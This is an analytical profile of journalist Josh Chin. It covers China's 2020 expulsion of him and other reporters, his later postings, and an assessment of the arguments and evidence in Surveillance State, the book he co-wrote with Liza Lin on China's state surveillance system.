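Chin told Chinoy that American officials had argued for years about whether to restrict Chinese state journalists in return for China's limits on foreign reporters. Until Trump, the officials who thought this would betray free speech had always won. Several of the reporters who had to leave in March felt that the new approach had given Beijing an excuse to expel them. Ian Johnson of the New York Times called it an own goal because China could claim to be expelling fewer people than Washington had, while getting rid of the reporters who did the deepest work. In May the United States went further and limited Chinese journalists' visas to 90 days.

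Chin worried that coverage would become more polarised, because reporters outside China end up writing about political and economic conflict. He said it had become "almost impossible" to write a China story that was about people. Matt DeButts and Jennifer Pan looked for such effects in a 2024 study of more than 32,000 articles published between January 2019 and November 2021, which the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarises in *Does Expelling Foreign Journalists Change News Coverage of China?* Although China expelled 19 journalists in spring 2020, about half of the three papers' correspondents in the country, they found no significant change in the tone of the coverage, the variety of sources, or the share of stories that began with something the government did. The papers seem to have coped by pooling their work, since more articles carried several names.

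This surprising result counts against the gloomier predictions, but it doesn't really settle Chin's point. An article can quote the same mix of sources without including a scene from anyone's life. Also, the researchers compared the three papers with outlets that had kept their reporters, many of whom couldn't travel freely during the pandemic either. If all the outlets lost the human stories at once, the comparison would not show it.

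In November 2021, a day after a video summit between Joe Biden and Xi, the two governments agreed to relax the restrictions. Each side would issue year-long visas, and the three newspapers could send correspondents to China again. Shear (2021) reported in *U.S. and China Agree to Ease Restrictions on Journalists* that it was unclear whether the agreement covered the people China had expelled. There is no public sign that China has readmitted Chin, Deng or Wen.

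### The Don Bolles Medal

In 2021 the three shared the Don Bolles Medal with Chris Buckley of the New York Times, who had also reported from Wuhan and had to leave mainland China when his press card ran out. The American association Investigative Reporters and Editors gives the medal for courage in the face of intimidation. It commemorates an Arizona Republic reporter who died in a car bombing in 1976 while investigating land fraud. (The biographies of Chin at ChinaFile and Pan Macmillan both call it the "Dan Bolles Medal".)

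IRE's *Don Bolles Medal awarded for courageous China reporting* cites Chin's work on high-tech control in Xinjiang, the demolition of Uyghur neighbourhoods, and Huawei's help to African governments. It credits Deng with raising questions about the accuracy of China's Covid tests, and Wen with showing how the authorities in Xinjiang had moved from camps to subtler controls. IRE believed all four had suffered retaliation for their reporting. It may be right, but its evidence is the same articles, and it offers no new information about what officials were thinking.

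### His posts since leaving

Chin kept his job at the Journal after the expulsion. The Lowy Institute's *Panel Discussion* of 30 April 2020, in which he appeared with two other Beijing correspondents, billed him as the paper's deputy China bureau chief "in exile". His New America fellowship also dates from that year. China Law & Policy lists the fellowship among his successes before the expulsion, but it also lists the Loeb Award there, as if he had just won it, so it is unclear whether the fellowship came before or after the expulsion.

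Accounts of where he lived next seem to conflict mainly because people kept using old biographies. He flew from Beijing to Japan and then moved to Taiwan. An undated Telum Media notice records his arrival in Taipei, where he would continue to manage the paper's general news coverage of China and its growing presence abroad. By September 2022 he was dividing his time between Taiwan and Seoul, before settling in Seoul. In August 2023 the host of Gaslit Nation introduced him with the 2022 biography, and a few minutes later he told her he was now based in Seoul.

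He remained deputy bureau chief throughout, running political and general news coverage of China, though he could no longer report from there. Roush reported that the Journal named him senior global correspondent in December 2024. Chin wrote on LinkedIn that the new job involved covering stories "where geopolitics collide with tech, money and power". He expected to keep writing a good deal about China, but with more freedom to report from elsewhere.

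## What do he and Liza Lin argue in Surveillance State, and does it hold up?

*Surveillance State* came out in September 2022, five years after the Journal series it grew out of. Chin and Lin argue that the Chinese Communist Party is trying to create a new way of governing, in which the state collects enough data on people to predict and steer what they do. They think this appeals to some Chinese citizens as much as it terrifies others, and that democracies have not worked out what to offer instead.

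They divided the work roughly according to their earlier reporting. Chin told Kuo that he took Xinjiang, Uganda, New York, Shenzhen and most of the elite politics, while Lin took Hangzhou and the Chinese and American technology companies. They shared some chapters, including the one on privacy. Lin said they both started out assuming that all state surveillance was bad, and changed their minds when they met people who liked it.

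### Society as an engineering problem

All governments collect information about the people they rule. Chin's example is ancient Rome, which surveyed its population to know whom to tax and draft. In CBS News' *China's buildup of the surveillance state*, he reserves the term "surveillance state" for states that can't separate governing from advanced surveillance technology. He told Barboza that Israel tracks Palestinians for security, but that China's leaders also want to "shape behavior".

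Chin described the ideal to Selinger in *A warning from China's surveillance state*. Algorithms would run transport, health care and electricity so smoothly that people would have little reason to object to anything. The state would instantly detect the few who still objected and send them for re-education.

Chin and Lin trace this ambition to Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist. ChinaFile's *The American-Trained Rocket Scientist Who Shaped China's Surveillance System* (2022), an excerpt from the book, says Qian was born in Hangzhou in 1911 and went to the United States on a scholarship. At 37 he became founding director of a jet propulsion centre at the California Institute of Technology. In the 1950s the FBI accused him of being a communist, and he spent more than a year largely confined to his home in Los Angeles.

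There Qian read *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Cybernetics is the study of how information can be used to control a system. Chin gives the example of a gunner trying to shoot down a plane, who with enough data on how pilots fly can use a model to predict where the plane will go next. Qian wrote his own book applying the idea to engineering. He then returned to China, in exchange for captured American airmen, and helped create its missile programme.

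Later in his career, Qian applied the same thinking to society. Chin explains in Democracy Paradox's *Josh Chin on China's Surveillance State* that Qian believed one could engineer a society much as one engineers a missile, given enough data and the right tools. The original American cyberneticists had resisted this step because they doubted that anyone could get good enough data. In 1989, on the day the reformist leader Hu Yaobang died, Qian published an essay warning that a society falls into chaos if its ideological, political and economic subsystems are out of harmony. Hu's death set off the Tiananmen protests, which must have made the theory more persuasive to Party leaders. The Party's main academy for senior officials later taught Qian's ideas.

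The Party did not have the technology to act on them for another two decades. Chin and Lin think a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou in 2011 was a turning point, because the Party lost control of the story online. Officials and government advisers told them that the Party decided around then to make technology work in its favour. Within a few years, deep learning and networked cameras had made much of this possible.

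It is harder to say how much Qian's ideas explain what officials do now. Chin himself calls them "a very high-level notion" and says lower officials think more about security and convenience. Some local documents do contain ideas like Qian's. For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents. Officials in Xiqiao, a township in southern China, listed human needs such as food, housing, health care and entertainment, and planned 300 facial recognition cameras to cover the places where people met those needs.

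But numerous other documents use identical words to give an older reason for buying cameras, which is that people can now travel easily, "band together" and "stir up trouble". This is ordinary policing of possible troublemakers. The evidence better supports the claim that the Party's leaders hope to remould everyone than the claim that local police are buying equipment to do it.

### The same tools in Hangzhou

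Chin and Lin examined one system in Xinjiang that sorted people into "safe", "average" and "unsafe". Buying petrol too often or having a digital Koran could count against them. Lin found much the same equipment, often from the same manufacturers, in Hangzhou, a wealthy eastern city where Alibaba and the camera maker Hikvision have their headquarters.

Alibaba developed Hangzhou's "city brain", which combines video from road junctions with location data from cars. It keeps lights green for longer when traffic is heavy and alerts police to accidents. Lin says the city dropped from the fifth most congested in China to the 57th in a couple of years. She also interviewed a man whose mother was taken to hospital after falling into a river. The ambulance driver switched on a system that turned every light on the route green, which halved the journey time.

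Hangzhou also uses cameras to spot litter and unlicensed street vendors. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022), the two reporters describe visiting the control room. The local commander said his street patrols had found 2,600 possible violations in six months, while the AI system had flagged 19,000. He no longer needed the people watching the screens, but would have felt bad about firing them.

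These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The commander counted alerts but didn't say how many were correct or whether the streets got cleaner. The congestion ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the cameras. The ambulance is a better example, though it is only one journey.

Chin and Lin's political argument, however, depends more on whether residents believe in the benefits, and many do. ChinaFile cites a 2019 Chinese survey in which about two-thirds of respondents agreed that facial recognition had made places such as schools and public transport safer, while 57 percent worried that somebody could track their movements. People chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country, but they suggest that many people feel both safer and worried about being tracked.

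### Systems that people only have to believe in

Lin read a state media report that facial recognition was helping to find lost children and elderly people with dementia at a Hangzhou housing compound. She spent a day there asking residents whether they knew a family the system had helped. A promotional video in the management office showed a lost child being brought home with the system's help. The woman at the counter told Lin, "Oh, that was me", and explained that the people in the video had been acting.

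Several other success stories that Chin and Lin checked were exaggerated or invented. Chin said this annoyed them at first because they needed examples for the book. Then they decided that these stories, which they called "Potemkin AI", were part of how the system works, because the stories also lead people to police themselves.

Chin noticed the effect on himself when he landed in Tokyo after his expulsion and felt "this immense weight" lift. But he was a foreign reporter with good reason to think someone was listening. He also told Barboza that when he and Lin began, they could hardly find anyone outside Xinjiang with an opinion about surveillance, and that most people didn't notice it. People who don't notice surveillance can't be adjusting their behaviour because of it. The argument probably holds for journalists, activists and others who expect trouble, but less so for everyone else.

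### The pandemic

Shortly before China expelled him in early 2020, Chin watched the managers of his large Beijing apartment complex close every entrance but one. Residents needed passes to leave and return. He recognised the method from Xinjiang, where officials called it "closed-style management". In 2017 a Chinese human-rights lawyer had told him that Xinjiang was a preview of what was coming for the whole country, but Chin had thought that was an exaggeration.

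Smartphone health codes then tracked people's movements and rated the risk that they would spread the virus. Chin compares this to the way police in Xinjiang rated Uyghurs for exposure to "ideological viruses". In her review of the book for NPR, published by Michigan Public, Emily Feng describes how authorities in Zhengzhou turned the codes of hundreds of protesters red after a local bank had defrauded them of their savings. The officials responsible were reprimanded.

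The methods do resemble Xinjiang's, but that doesn't prove they came from there. More than a decade ago, Chinese cities were using "grid management", in which each local worker keeps watch over a few hundred households. Beijing could have sealed off its apartment complexes without Xinjiang's example. Lin's more modest claim, that Xinjiang gave officials practice and so let them expand the systems faster, is easier to accept.

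Early in the pandemic, most Chinese people Chin and Lin spoke to were happy to give up some privacy in return for a fairly normal life. The Omicron variant then spread too fast for contact tracing, and the government used its surveillance to enforce lockdowns instead. In an interview published on 1 December 2022, they suggested that surveillance might be enough to keep the lockdown policy going. "It no longer matters if people disagree with Xi," they said, because he had the tools to enforce his will.

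This was wrong, or at least much too strong. Protests had already broken out in late November after a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December. Chin later changed his view, telling Byler that there was a limit to the control people would accept and that the Party had reached it. He thinks Xinjiang has no such limit, because Uyghurs are too frightened to resist. Most of the protesters in Urumqi were Han Chinese, although the fire had killed Uyghurs.

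### The American suppliers

American companies were selling to Chinese police from the start. At trade fairs around 2000, Sun Microsystems and Cisco showed their products alongside Canada's Nortel and Germany's Siemens. Sun sold the police a system that helped them build their first national fingerprint database. Twenty years later, Chinese companies were making the surveillance systems, and American companies mostly supplied parts and money.

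In 2018 Chin and Lin analysed a list of 37 Chinese companies that an industry association had recognised for breakthrough work on Safe City systems. About half had ties to American companies. Lin called these supply-chain relationships, but her examples included Silver Lake, an investment firm, and SoftBank, which is Japanese. The figure is therefore imprecise, and it doesn't measure how much any of the Chinese companies depended on its American partner.

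The government contracts are better evidence. Chin and Lin went through hundreds of them and found officials asking for Seagate or Western Digital hard drives by name, or for a particular Intel or Nvidia chip. The two drive makers also adapted some of their products for surveillance. American investors helped Chinese startups grow. Fidelity, Silver Lake and the chip company Qualcomm all invested in SenseTime before it went public.

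According to Lin, suppliers usually say their chips have so many uses that they can't tell who the final customer is, a defence she calls "a bit of a cop-out". There is some truth in it. Nvidia's graphics chips were originally for video games, and when the United States restricted one of its chips in 2022, Lin found several sellers offering versions of it on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. But she and Chin had also found many American companies actively marketing their chips to Chinese police, and those companies had reason to expect that the police would use them.

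American sanctions had obvious gaps. The US government put SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary on a trade blacklist, but the Shanghai subsidiary could still buy American chips. A separate investment blacklist named the Hong Kong subsidiary but not the Cayman Islands company that sold shares to the public.

Later investigations support Chin and Lin's account. Dake Kang, Garance Burke and colleagues at the Associated Press won the Pulitzer Prize for international reporting for an investigation of mass surveillance tools "created in Silicon Valley, advanced in China" and now spreading worldwide (Pulitzer Prizes, 2026). According to the prize citation, the US Border Patrol has been using such tools in secret, which is close to what Chin and Lin warned might happen. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, reports references to American and Taiwanese technology in government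 documents about Xinjiang data centres from 2024 and 2025.

But China needs American suppliers less than it did. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), another C4ADS report, finds that surveillance projects in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong now rely largely on domestic distributors, especially China's three biggest telecoms companies. Sanctions on foreign manufacturers therefore achieve less, though some foreign companies are still involved. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that a subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million for supplying the Hong Kong police with palm print and fingerprint systems.

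### Whataboutism and culture

The book also covers an early facial recognition case in New York, in which the public defender Kaitlin Jackson represented a man accused of stealing socks from a TJ Maxx. Some readers might call this "whataboutism", answering a criticism by pointing at someone else's faults. Kuo asked whether all this attention to America might weaken criticism of what China is doing in Xinjiang.

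Chin replied that they simply wanted to give the fullest picture they could, and that China was in fact using a lot of American technology. His answer is fair, particularly since neither author treats the two countries as equivalent. Lin points out that Chinese police need only a senior officer's signature to get a person's data from a technology company, whereas American police would need a judge. (Chin notes that American police can also buy some data from brokers, so this safeguard has holes.)

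Kuo also raised the charge of "techno Orientalism", meaning that Chin and Lin might be treating a taste for social engineering as peculiarly Chinese. Chin said this had never entered his mind. He pointed out that Wiener was American, and that the leaders of the Soviet Union and East Germany had similar utopian ideas but lacked the technology to carry them out. His reply is convincing about where the ideas came from.

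Chin admits that he began with the stereotype that Chinese people don't care about privacy. The artist Xu Bing had made a feature film entirely from surveillance footage, much of it from a website where the internet company Qihoo streamed its customers' home security cameras. The streams were public by default, and Chin took this as proof. Then a woman wrote a furious post about the site, which had shown young girls in dance classes, and the outcry forced Qihoo to shut it down.

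Lin now thinks that nobody likes being watched, and that Chinese people have only recently become aware of the idea of privacy. Chin says the word for privacy did not appear in the official dictionary until the 1990s, although he told Selinger it was the late 1970s. Either way, people can resent an intrusion even if the dictionary has no word for it.

Chin and Lin have a better explanation for why Chinese anger about privacy falls mostly on companies. State media encourage that anger, and a strict new data protection law limits what companies may do but leaves the security agencies free to collect what they want. State media did not report it when someone offered for sale a billion people's records from an unsecured Shanghai police database. If people can safely complain only about companies, we can't infer much about Chinese culture from their silence about the police.

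### How much can the state see?

The book is more careful on this question than the 2017 headline about an "all-seeing" state. In *The Mandarin in the Machine*, a review in the Journal of Democracy, Dobson (2022) notes that Chin and Lin describe data scattered among thousands of agencies that don't easily share it. Local officials also have reason to sabotage the system, because it might reveal their failings to superiors.

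Batke and Ohlberg's study supports them. At least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019, but the study calls the result an "unfinished patchwork". Chongxin county in Gansu wanted nearly 400 new cameras but listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* adds that no single database holds all the country's surveillance data, though officials know this and are trying to fix it. The procurement notices show what officials wanted to buy, not how well it worked. They also stop in May 2020, before the government had finished building its pandemic systems.

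Kondi's report is more recent and sounds more alarming. She drew on about 346,000 procurement records and concluded that "the same architecture" of surveillance underlies Chinese control in all four regions. Police are the main buyers and are acquiring AI systems that identify people by their bodies. But police forces can buy similar equipment from the same companies without connecting it, so her findings don't contradict ChinaFile's.

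Kondi's report supports Chin and Lin's view that Xinjiang is not a special case, though she describes Tibet as the prototype for surveillance that the authorities later scaled up in Xinjiang. She chose regions where surveillance has harmed people most, so her report offers little evidence about cities like Hangzhou.

### The reviews

Most of the prominent reviews were favourable. Dobson called the book "deeply valuable" and Chin and Lin "fair and unflinching". Feldstein (2022) wrote in *'Surveillance State' Explores Scope of China's Tactics That 'Deft the Imagination'* that the book painted "a damning picture" of what unchecked governments can do with technology. Neville-Hadley found it "thoroughly researched" in *Inside the surveillance state*.

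Emily Feng praised Chin and Lin for avoiding speculation, but pointed out that they had done most of their reporting before the pandemic and that neither was based in China during it. This is probably the book's main weakness, since the pandemic was the largest test of the systems it describes. Feng went further than Chin and Lin, writing less than three months before the protests that China had achieved "absolute social control".

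A less enthusiastic review in Commonweal accepted that surveillance had improved some people's lives in Hangzhou but called it "telling" that the chapter on the benefits was the shortest in the book. China Law & Policy's *Book Review* (2023) gave the book three and a half stars out of five.

### Chin on AI and authoritarian power

Chin doesn't think AI runs the whole Chinese system. In 2023 he told Democracy Paradox that people still make some of the decisions about who goes to the camps in Xinjiang, and that the main police platform there is important because it can combine many kinds of data quickly, which doesn't necessarily take AI. He considers China very good at facial recognition and at identifying people by how they walk. But he thinks it is much easier to use technology "as a stick than as a carrot". A government can track people and lock down cities, but it probably can't yet understand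 individuals well enough to guide them gently. By this account, the Party is still a long way from Qian's engineered society.

Even so, he expects the technology to strengthen authoritarian governments. He cites Sheena Greitens, a scholar at the University of Texas, who counted 80 countries where Chinese companies had sold state surveillance systems by 2020. Few of those governments could copy China, which has a central identity database and an enormous, fairly competent bureaucracy. Chin believes Beijing mainly wants the world to accept that any government may use these tools however it likes, much as Beijing argues that every government may censor the internet.

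Chin complains that democracies have no clear answer to this. Americans tend to dismiss the technology as all bad while their police adopt it, and the United States has no general privacy law. After some states banned abortion, he warned that police there could ask Google who had searched for abortions. He wants voters to weigh the harms and benefits before deciding what to allow, and Lin wants an international standard that China helps to write. This is the least developed part of their argument, because neither says in much detail what the rules should be.

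In these interviews Chin treats AI as a tool that governments use, and does not discuss wider risks such as people losing control of it. When Selinger asked whether the United States could become more like China, he said two years earlier he would have answered "there's no way". By 2022 he thought some form of "techno-authoritarianism" could take hold there too.
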